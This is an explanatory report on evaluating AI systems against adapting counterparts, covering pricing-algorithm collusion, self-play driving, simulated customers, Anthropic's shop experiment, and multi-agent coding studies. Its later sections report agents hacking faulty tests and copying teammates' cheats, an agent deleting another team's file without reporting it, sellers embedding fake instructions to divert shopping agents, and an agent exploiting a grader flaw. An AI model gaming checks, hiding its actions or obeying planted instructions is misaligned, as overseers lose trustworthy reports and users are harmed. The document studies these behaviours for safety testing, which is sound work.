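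When an agent adapts, testers also have to measure different things. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers detecting when other agents' behavior changes. To test a system with such a detector, testers need to change its partner's behavior halfway through and record any harm that occurs before the system adjusts.

#### Melting Pot

Finding enough human partners is slow and expensive. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses trained programs as background players instead. Melting Pot has 21 games for two to sixteen players and about 85 test scenarios. Developers can train their agents in each game as much as they like, but the agents meet the background players only in the test. The background players were also trained with reinforcement learning, using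 rewards chosen to produce particular behavior, such as helping to clean a river only when others are cleaning it.

Leibo and colleagues illustrate their aim with the example of a self-driving car maker that can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. A competitor's recall could suddenly change their share. Some scenarios therefore put a few of the tested agents among many unfamiliar agents, and others put a few unfamiliar agents among many tested ones. A third kind uses only copies of one agent, to test what happens if everyone behaves the same way. A car that always yields might do well in ordinary traffic but get stuck when it meets a copy of itself.

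Several agents with high training scores did badly in the tests. The clearest cases are agents rewarded for the group's score. In two of the coordination games, some of them did as well in training as selfish agents but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had trained only with cooperative partners, so defectors could exploit them. But in the river-cleaning game, only the agents rewarded for the group's score learned anything useful, so these results don't show that selfish training is better in general.

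For a safety assessor, the most valuable part may be a secondary measure, the background players' score, which shows whether the tested agents do well at their expense. The tested agents' score alone would not show this.

The background players are unfamiliar to the agents being tested, and some respond to what those agents do, but none learns during a test. The second version, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), keeps this protocol. A good result is therefore evidence that an agent does well when it first meets a stranger, but not that it would still do well after many encounters, when the stranger could have learned from them.

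### Harm that appears only when both sides learn

Overcharging by pricing software is the best-studied harm that arises when both sides learn and that tests against fixed rivals would hardly reveal.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeats the standard experiment, by Calvano and colleagues (2020), with 1,024 pairs of programs. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round, both choose one of 15 prices at the same time, knowing only the two prices from the round before. Each firm uses *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the long-run profit expected from each price in each situation and updates it as results come in. If each firm chose its most profitable price against the other's in a single round, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist would charge about 1.93.

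The collusion index measures where the average price falls between these two:

index = (average price − 1.47) / (1.93 − 1.47)

After two million rounds of learning together, the average index was 0.67, which corresponds to a price of nearly 1.78. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then froze the same programs and ran them against nine scripted rivals. The index averaged 0.155 and was only 0.22 even against a rival that always charged the monopoly price. A regulator who tested each firm's program against scripts would see prices a sixth of the way to the monopoly level, although the two programs set prices two thirds of the way there when they run against each other.

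A firm that starts learning from scratch against a scripted rival may not learn to collude either. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains why a firm cannot learn to collude with a rival that sets prices at random. Such a rival never responds to a price cut, so the firm has no reason to avoid making one.

#### What cross-play gets wrong

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen programs from different runs, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. This is a loss of 80% as measured by joint-policy correlation, larger than on any of the Laser Tag maps. Here the loss benefits customers, because programs that did not learn together overcharge less.

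Mixing up the firms may not solve the problem. In a similar experiment, Calvano and colleagues let the rematched programs keep learning. The firms' extra profit, measured on a scale from competition to monopoly, fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. Cross-play with frozen programs would not have shown this recovery.

#### The dispute about punishment

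Economists disagree about what keeps the prices high. Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to undercut the other for one round. The other firm then lowered its price too, and both prices later rose again. The researchers interpreted this as a learned punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable, as in a human cartel.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same drop and recovery, and the one-round undercut lost money in 92% of their pairs. But the rival reacted in much the same way when they forced a firm to *raise* its price, which a cartel would have no reason to punish. They also calculated each firm's best response to its frozen partner, which would earn the firm 17.5% more on average. In their view, the prices persist because neither firm tries the price cuts that would be profitable.

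The calculation is strong evidence that retaliation does not deter every profitable price cut in this simple market, though retaliation that makes the most obvious cut unprofitable may still help keep prices high. The dispute matters for remedies because, if prices stay high only because nobody tries cutting them, a newcomer that experimented with prices might break up the arrangement. It matters less for detecting the harm, since both sides find high prices.

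It is less clear how far the result applies outside the simulation. With the same amount of training, the index fell from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.23 with 200, and real shops can choose from far more than 15. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that Q-learning is too slow to learn live in a real market, so firms would have to train it in self-play first. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that other algorithms learned to collude much faster in some runs.

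According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a 2024 study of German petrol stations found that profit margins rose when both firms in a two-firm local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. A trial of the software at one station, with a competitor that didn't use it, would have shown no rise in margins. The trial might also have ended too early to detect collusion, since *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* cites field evidence that collusion took a couple of years to develop.

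#### Recording harm over time

When every agent keeps learning, the tester should measure harm at regular intervals and publish the whole series. In a hypothetical example, an automated car causes 1 injury per million encounters in its first quarter on the road, 6 in the second as people start to test it, 4 in the third and 2 in the fourth as both sides adjust. A test before release would find a rate of 1 and a test at the end of the year would find 2, but the actual rate over the year, assuming equal traffic in each quarter, is 3.25.

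### Driving policies that learned only from each other

So far, agents that learned together have mostly done badly with strangers. The strongest evidence to the contrary is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), in which a team at Apple trained a driving policy without any human data in a simulator called Gigaflow. One neural network controlled up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated town, and it covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days.

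All the road users ran the same network, but each got its own random reward weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, obeying red lights and so on. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. No agent could see another's weights, so each had to cope with all of these behaviors.

The policy then beat the best specialised systems on three public benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five of them. So self-play can produce a driver that copes with agents other than copies of itself.

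#### Who else was on the road

The cars in CARLA follow hand-written rules, and some events are scripted, such as a pedestrian running out in front of the tested car. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars use versions of the Intelligent Driver Model. The paper describes driving "amidst recorded human drivers", but in Waymax only the routes come from the recordings, while the model controls acceleration and braking. The benchmarks therefore show that the policy can handle unfamiliar reactive traffic, which most self-play agents have not managed, but none of the counterparts adapt.

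The paper's best-known figure is an average of 17.5 years of driving, or over 3 million kilometres, between incidents. It was measured in traffic where the same network drove every car, with all the weights set to put safety first, so it would be on the diagonal of a cross-play matrix. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare it with the American average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but American drivers share the road with people who are drunk, distracted or in a hurry.

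#### Attempts to repeat it

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained self-play drivers with one fixed reward instead of many random ones. These drivers had almost no at-fault collisions in traffic made up of drivers like themselves. In IDM traffic, their at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high and didn't improve steadily over 100 billion steps of training. The researchers conclude that more self-play alone won't close the gap, and they credit Gigaflow's varied rewards with narrowing it.

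The collision rates support this better than the overall scores do. On a set of difficult scenes, the self-play driver's score fell 22%, from 59.5 in its own kind of traffic to 46.7 in IDM traffic. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the nuPlan tests, dropped 17% even though it had never trained with either kind of traffic. Most of the self-play driver's drop may therefore be due to IDM cars being harder to drive among. It still outscored the rule-based and imitation-trained planners in those scenes in both kinds of traffic.

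A group at the University of Tartu in Estonia followed Gigaflow more closely, varying the rewards but using a network a tenth of the size and training it on much less driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports driving scores of about 30 on CARLA's standard test routes, where Gigaflow scored 93. Most of the shortfall came from mistakes that had little to do with other road users. The cars took wrong turns, didn't stop at stop signs when nobody was coming, and sometimes used the oncoming lane to get round the line at a red light. The better of the group's two networks collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did.

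In one of their failures, the car pulled out to overtake while a simulated car was coming the other way. Both braked in time but then stayed stopped, because neither made room for the other. A human driver would probably have waved or backed up.

Training on more maps helps too. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that, in IDM traffic, at-fault collisions occurred in 42.8% of runs after self-play on 10 maps, 5.8% after 1,000 and 3.8% after 50,000. With 100 maps, adding half an hour of human driving data cut the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also finds that performance keeps improving with more self-play, and that the skills carry over to real-world sensor data. But *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers that learn only from rewards may behave in ways people can't predict and so fail to coordinate with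 them safely.

Varied self-play probably prepares a car well for unfamiliar road users, including people who have become bolder, since some of the simulated drivers were very bold. But those drivers were bold because of random weights, rather than because they had learned when this particular car gives way. To test whether this matters, a tester could freeze the trained policy, let some of the other road users keep learning against it, and see whether it still achieves the 17.5-year result.

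### Who learns, how fast, and when to stop

Cross-play takes little extra work once several training runs exist, so it makes sense to start there. Whether to go further depends on which agents will be learning after release.

| Who learns during the test | What the result estimates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Harm when the system first meets strangers | Anything the strangers work out later |
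| Only the counterparts | Harm between two updates of the system | The effect of retraining the system |
| Only the system | Whether retraining helps with today's counterparts | How they respond to the retrained system |
| Everyone | Where repeated updates and responses could lead | Whether real people would learn the same things |

How fast each agent learns matters as much as which agents learn. In matching pennies, the matcher wins half the stages if both players retrain after every stage. If the matcher retrains only after every tenth stage, it wins one stage in ten, because the opponent needs only one stage to adapt. Similarly, if a car's software changes every three months and other drivers learn its habits in a week, the car is effectively frozen for most of that time, and training an opponent against the frozen version is a reasonable approximation. Two pricing programs that both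 update every hour need a test in which both learn. If the tester doesn't know the real speeds, it would help to run the test at several speed ratios and report the worst result.

More memory makes learners steadier but slower to change. If both players in matching pennies respond to the other's whole history instead of only the last stage, each player's long-run average approaches an even mix of heads and tails. Lanctot and colleagues mention this as a known result for zero-sum games. But each player still shows the same side for long stretches, which get longer as the history grows. A test with long-memory learners therefore has to run longer before its average means much.

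The hardest decision is when to stop training, because the learners may never settle. Calvano and colleagues stopped when the programs' choices had been stable for 100,000 rounds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped most of their runs after a fixed two million steps. When they retrained five pairs with the stricter rule, the amount a firm could gain by switching to its best response fell from 17.5% to 10.4%, so the stopping rule alone can change a result considerably.

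Stability can also be an artefact of the training method. Learning programs usually try random actions at first, then do so less and less until they stop. The pricing programs settled down partly because they had stopped trying new prices. People don't stop experimenting on a schedule. Once a simulation seems to have settled, the tester can switch the experimenting back on or replace one agent with a newcomer, then keep recording harm until it returns to its old level or levels off at a new one.

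## Test language-model agents against users and agents that respond

The pricing programs and simulated drivers learned through training. A language-model agent can change its behaviour without further training, because it acts on the text it reads, including a customer's story or a colleague's work. The people who deal with it can also learn its habits, and they only have to type a message to try something out.

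### Who plays the other side

The simplest tests use a scripted counterpart, which sends the agent a fixed list of messages regardless of how the agent replies. In other tests, the agent clicks through a copy of a shop or booking site whose pages follow fixed rules. These tests include no seller who could notice that the visitors are now machines and rewrite the pages for them.

To test agents on tasks that involve conversation, developers usually use a *simulated user*, a language model instructed to play the customer. *τ-bench* (2024) is the best-known test of this kind, with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecoms help desk where the simulated customer also has tools and must carry out some of the steps. Agents did markedly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves. *T1-Bench* (2026)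 also runs its conversations between two models.

The people running such a test often choose which model plays the customer. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training one model to imitate others, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the customer in τ²-bench, and used a release that corrected more than 75 of the shop and airline tasks. Two τ²-bench scores are therefore hard to compare unless both reports name the customer model and the release.

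#### One conversation, from brief to score

One of the airline tasks asks for a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. (The details below are invented, but the steps follow the benchmark.)

The simulated user gets a brief to fly on Friday afternoon, pay at most $300 and check one bag. The agent doesn't see the brief, but it has the airline's policy and tools for looking up customers, searching flights and making bookings.

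The simulated user asks for a flight to Seattle. The agent asks for a customer number and a date, searches, and offers two flights. The user picks the one at 2 pm and mentions the bag. The agent states the total price and asks for confirmation, then enters the booking in the database. The user thanks it and ends the conversation.

A program then compares the database with the single correct final state that the benchmark's designers specified in advance. A booking without the bag fails, and so does a correct booking with a change that nobody asked for. If the task requires the agent to tell the customer something, such as the total price, the program also searches the agent's messages for it. The agent scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

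This scoring would catch a refund that the policy forbids, because the database would be wrong. But a forgotten bag also scores 0. To get a harm rate H from the results, a tester has to count the failures that would have hurt somebody.

The simulated user is a reactive counterpart. It starts each conversation with its brief and no memory of earlier ones, and it pursues only the goals in that brief.

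A simulated user can also spoil the test without affecting the score. *UserProxyBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated users, warns that they may reveal information too early, invent facts or stop before the task is finished, so the agent no longer faces the intended problem. Developers also train agents with simulated users, and an agent could come to depend on their habits, much as CaRL seems to have done with IDM traffic.

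### Simulated customers and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task. They ran the same tasks with 31 models in the customer's role. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones. It therefore failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with those easiest models.

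Some of the reasons are visible in how the two kinds of customer write.

| Share of the customer's messages that ... | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite phrases | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Customers simulated by models also tend to give all their details at once, while people wait for the agent to ask for them. When something goes wrong, the simulated customers politely suggest another way instead of complaining as people do.

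Making a simulated customer behave more like a person is difficult. Success rates were lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users or people than with humans, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because the models followed their instructions poorly. In a small trial with 50 tasks, the researchers told a model about the differences they had found. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

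#### An error that goes both ways

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person did four of 18 shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks where the agent always failed with a simulated customer to tasks where it always succeeded.

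The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, compared with 50% with simulated customers on the same mix of tasks. The differences were larger on some tasks. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed every time with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

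The first of these errors may be partly due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using only five runs each, and an agent that succeeds 30% of the time will fail all five runs about one time in six. Some of the "hardest" tasks were therefore probably easier than they looked. But chance is a poor explanation for the second error. The agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks with that simulated customer, so luck in the sorting should, if anything, have made the later figure higher than 60%.

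The result also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. With the same agent, replacing one simulated customer with another raised the score on the full set of shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who caused each failure. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 49% of the failures and the customer alone caused 40%. With people, the agent caused about 25% and the customer caused 62%. A developer who excluded failures caused by customers would discard most of the failures with real people, which is the same problem as filtering crashes by blame.

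#### Whether the customer was satisfied

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the person whether the agent had done the task. People said it had in about 71% of the conversations automatically scored as failures, and in 67% of those scored as successes. The automatic score therefore gave almost no information about whether people thought the agent had succeeded.

For a safety test, this doesn't necessarily count against the score. A customer who talks an agent into a forbidden refund will be very satisfied, so a tester who measured satisfaction would reward the agent for giving in.

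Both studies show that simulated customers are biased stand-ins for cooperative people and, overall, make the agent look better than it would with those people. Both provide little evidence about customers who adapt, because the participants were playing customers in fixed shopping tasks and could not keep any refund. The studies improve the estimate of σ₀, but a tester still needs evidence about people with something to gain.

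### The shopkeeper

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, worked with the AI testing company Andon Labs to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. The customers were Anthropic's staff, who tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

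Claudius refused requests for dangerous items, but staff talked it into handing out many discount codes, and it let other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. When told that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

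Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which newer Claude models ran the shop and it began to make money. Claudius could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also got a manager, another AI agent whose approval it needed for financial decisions.

After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each costing the shop the full price. A test that counted only discounts would have shown a large improvement. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its blind spots.

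#### Customers who moved on

The customers had also changed. Anthropic says its staff had grown tired of pressing for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager, and Claudius eventually announced that a staff member had been elected chief executive.

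π and σ changed in the same months, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in discounts came from the better system. Anthropic could have separated the two effects by keeping the old version running in one office and using the new one in another.

Later the staff's attacks slowed, probably because the novelty had worn off. This lends some support to the guess that people who only want to see what a machine will do eventually lose interest. A quiet period is therefore weak evidence of safety. Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things for free.

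Defences that hold against a fixed set of attacks often fail when attackers can revise their attempts, as the shop's customers did in *Project Vend*.

Anthropic's staff knew how language models work, had months to practise, and enjoyed embarrassing the shop. Their success is therefore better evidence of what determined customers can achieve than of what most customers will try.

### Agents that sell to agents

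The other side may also be an agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulates a market in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, and the shopping agent has to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay.

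In one experiment, some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. There were five kinds: invented awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and two versions of a text that posed as an instruction to the shopping agent. The measure was how many of three possible payments went to the manipulating business.

The manipulation had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average number of diverted payments mostly stayed below one, though it reached 1.6 for Gemini with the stronger false instruction. With GPT-4o and two small open models, false instructions often diverted every payment. The invented awards and reviews also misled the small models.

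Every model also showed a more ordinary weakness, a bias toward the first offer. When several businesses made offers, the shopping agents accepted the first 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. GPT-4.1 compared offers more than the others did, but it still took the first in 60% of the contractor cases and the third in only 13%.

No seller in this market exploited that habit, because none could learn about it. Bansal and colleagues describe their markets as static, with no agent required to learn from earlier results, and the manipulative texts never changed. A real seller who noticed the pattern would answer within a second and worry less about the price. The experiment therefore measured customers' losses only against sellers who didn't know how the buyers choose, and it tested Sonnet 4.5's immunity against only five texts.

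### A simulated customer that tries again

A tester could keep τ-bench's database and scoring and replace only the customer. The new customer would try to get as much money back as possible, remember its earlier conversations with the agent, and be able to try again after a refusal.

Repetition alone can make a rare failure much more likely to occur. Suppose an agent grants a forbidden refund in one conversation out of 100. A customer who starts 50 conversations will get at least one refund with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, if the attempts are independent. A customer who learns from each refusal should do better. The tester can plot harm against the number of attempts, as with trained opponents in traffic. The tester can also let successful customers pass notes to new ones, as people do online.

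Testers again need to choose the simulated customer's motive carefully. Most people who want a refund aren't trying to bankrupt the shop, and some would feel bad about lying, although the experiments with money games suggest that many feel less guilt towards a machine. But models that are too polite and cooperative as ordinary customers may also be bad at cheating, so a tester should check that the simulated customer finds at least the tricks that a few real people find in an afternoon.

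### Agents that copy one another

Colleagues can change an agent's behaviour even when, unlike customers and sellers, they want nothing from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports this effect in 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

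Each agent had to solve a programming problem. One of the tests it could run on its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade code written specially to satisfy the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task properly. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty, but it cheated if it wrote code to give the wrong answer the test expected.

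Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Other agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. An automatic check accepted any code that passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

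These agents' weights stayed the same throughout. The behaviour of such a model still depends on what the other agents have done, even though a developer may call it frozen because nobody retrains it.

#### Permission and method

An accepted cheat shows an agent both that cheating is tolerated and how to do it. Vaid separated these two effects by changing one thing at a time.

Agents cheated more when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, even when they had no other agent's work to copy. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a sentence that said this, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that didn't read it. The same sentence explains why 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before there was any work to look at.

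Seeing a cheat can lead agents to cheat even when the one they saw was rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

An honest teammate's warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat than afterwards. With the same warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when it was marked as accepted.

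The habit carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Losing the memory of the conversation removed most of the effect, which is another reason to check what a test erases between runs.

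#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached 12%.

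On the second problem used in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The paper gives this result only one sentence, but it matters for anyone using the 44% figure, because whether cheating spreads at all seems to depend heavily on the task.

How much an accepted cheat increases cheating also depends on the model. About 80% of the agents in the study were copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Every other OpenAI model Vaid tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. In one comparison, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated was 9% without an accepted cheat in view and 86% after seeing one, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so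 the ranking may change with the set-up.

Most of Vaid's experiments had to plant the first cheat, but a cheat has also arisen on its own and spread among agents. In a single run reported by the newsletter Import AI (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open problems with a shared library of results. After nearly an hour the group had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a flaw in the program that graded the answers. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the program had marked the other 34 as solved.

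### What a solo cheating rate can support

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on set tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

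Gray Swan's tasks differ from Vaid's, so the 0.8% and 94% figures don't measure the same thing. Vaid didn't test GPT-6.2 Astra, and the tracker doesn't show how the model would behave after seeing a colleague cheat and have the work accepted.

The tracker's rate does let us compare models, because they all face the same scenarios. A gap as large as 0.8% versus 62.8% is very unlikely to be luck. The rate can also show that a new version cheats more than the last. Since Gray Swan keeps the test items private, developers can't easily train on them.

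The 0.8% is less reliable as an absolute figure. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheated one time in five in a single scenario and never in the others. Its rate in ordinary work would then depend on how often that kind of situation comes up. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also treats its rates as lower bounds, because the automatic monitor it uses to measure attempted cheating may miss cases.

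Cawley (2026) makes a stronger claim in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that cheating on small tasks is a sign of trouble when the stakes are higher. This is plausible, and the carry-over in Vaid's experiments fits it, but a cheating rate from low-stakes scenarios doesn't measure how a model behaves at higher stakes. For a safety claim, the riskier inference is that a model that rarely cheats when working alone will also rarely cheat in a team.

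If each agent in a team independently has a 0.8% chance of cheating in a round, at least one will cheat in about 12% of rounds in a team of 16, and in 87% of rounds in a team of 256. A first cheat is therefore likely in a large group even when the solo rate is low, and the total harm depends on how many other agents copy it. A tester can measure this by putting one accepted cheat in the shared file and counting the agents that copy it. Mixing agents from different developers, as in a cross-play matrix, would show whether one company's agents pick up the habits of another's.

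Using a large number of tasks doesn't solve this problem either. OpenAI compared two of its models in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra got roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is precise for the company's own kind of work, but if the tasks come from staff who were used to an earlier model, they have the same limitation as traffic recorded around human-driven minivans.

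### Where the comparison with driving holds

Simulated customers and simulated traffic both react to the system being tested, and its score depends on which model controls them. People also learn that a shopkeeper agent rarely refuses requests, much as drivers may learn that a car always brakes.

In the crossing game, the severity of a collision limits how often a well-informed pedestrian steps out. A customer who asks for an undeserved refund has much less to lose, perhaps a minute of their time. If that minute is worth 20 cents to them and the refund is $20, asking is profitable on average as long as more than one in 100 attempts succeeds, unless the company closes the accounts of people it catches.

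Tricks also spread more easily against AI agents than against cars. Cars in a fleet share one policy too, but a driver who has found a weakness in it must be on the same road as one of the cars and carry out the manoeuvre. A message that works on an AI agent works for anybody who pastes it, and one model may serve millions of people. Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a day, and one customer in 1,000 uses a message that produces a $20 refund. The company loses $20,000 a day. If somebody posts the message and one customer in 20 uses it, the loss rises to $1 million a day. H can therefore rise fiftyfold overnight without any change in the agent, much faster than the road studies suggest.

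The developer can respond just as quickly, since one update changes every copy at once. The total loss depends on how soon the company notices the problem. If finding and fixing it takes three days, the company loses about $3 million. Once a message stops working, it stops costing the company money immediately. By contrast, pedestrians' habits may outlast a change in a car's software, because people learn about the new version only by encountering it. The update also changes every copy that was working well, so a mistake in it spreads as fast as the fix.

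Agents often work with copies of themselves, which is rarer on the road. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that agents that are safe individually often aren't safe as a group, and that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of one model. The shop's lenient manager is a mild example. But copies don't always share a weakness. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats even though it was the same model as the agents it reviewed. A third of those agents then cheated anyway. A tester can't assume that copies will fail together or catch each other's mistakes, so the tester has to run them in the roles they will have after release.

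## Choose a remedy and test it again

If people exploit an automated car, its developer can make it yield less readily, vary its behaviour or make it hard to tell from other cars. The developer can also accept the exploitation and give the car larger safety margins. A city can punish people who exploit the car. Each remedy changes what people gain by stepping or cutting in front of the car, so it changes how they will behave.

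### Why a safe car can't make threats

The crossing game shows why it is hard to make a car yield less. The table gives the seconds each side loses, with a collision again counting as a million. The other numbers are invented.

| | Car brakes | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian waits** | Pedestrian 10, car 5 | Pedestrian 10, car 0 |
| **Pedestrian steps out** | Pedestrian 0, car 5 | 1,000,000 each |

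A pedestrian who is sure that the car will brake saves 10 seconds by stepping out, but waiting is better if the pedestrian sees more than a one in 100,000 chance that the car will keep going. Even a tiny threat would therefore be enough to make pedestrians wait, if they believed it.

A threat to keep going works only if pedestrians believe the car would carry it out. Once somebody is in the road, braking loses the car 5 seconds and a collision loses it a million, so no responsible designer would tell it to keep going, and pedestrians can work this out. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a threat fails to deter because people can tell that whoever made it would back down. Millard-Ball remarks that a good way to win the game of chicken is to prefer death to losing, which an automated car can't do.

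*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models the encounter as a series of small games called Sequential Chicken. The car and the pedestrian approach the same point, and at every turn each chooses to go fast or slow. In the solution, both become more likely to give way as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to, so they occasionally collide.

The table has a similar solution, in which the car keeps going once in 100,000 encounters and the pedestrian steps out once in 200,000. That gives one collision in 20 billion encounters, assuming nobody steps out by mistake. If 1% of pedestrians do, the car hits one pedestrian in every 10 million encounters. The threat would also no longer be credible, again because the car would do better by always braking. It does better by keeping going only when fewer than one pedestrian in 200,000 steps out.

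### Milder penalties

Camara and Fox (2022) say in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* that programming occasional crashes is unethical, and warn that the law might treat such a crash as premeditated. They propose that the car impose a smaller penalty more often, mainly by coming close enough to make a pushy pedestrian uncomfortable. They also mention horns, jets of water and video billboards that draw attention to the offender.

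The earlier formula shows how often the car would have to do this. Stepping out pays when the chance of the penalty is below *b*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the time saved and *c* is now the cost of the penalty. For someone who would save 10 seconds:

| Cost of the penalty | How often the car must impose it |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 seconds (a collision) | 1 time in 100,000 |
| 100 seconds | 9% |
| 3 seconds | 77% |

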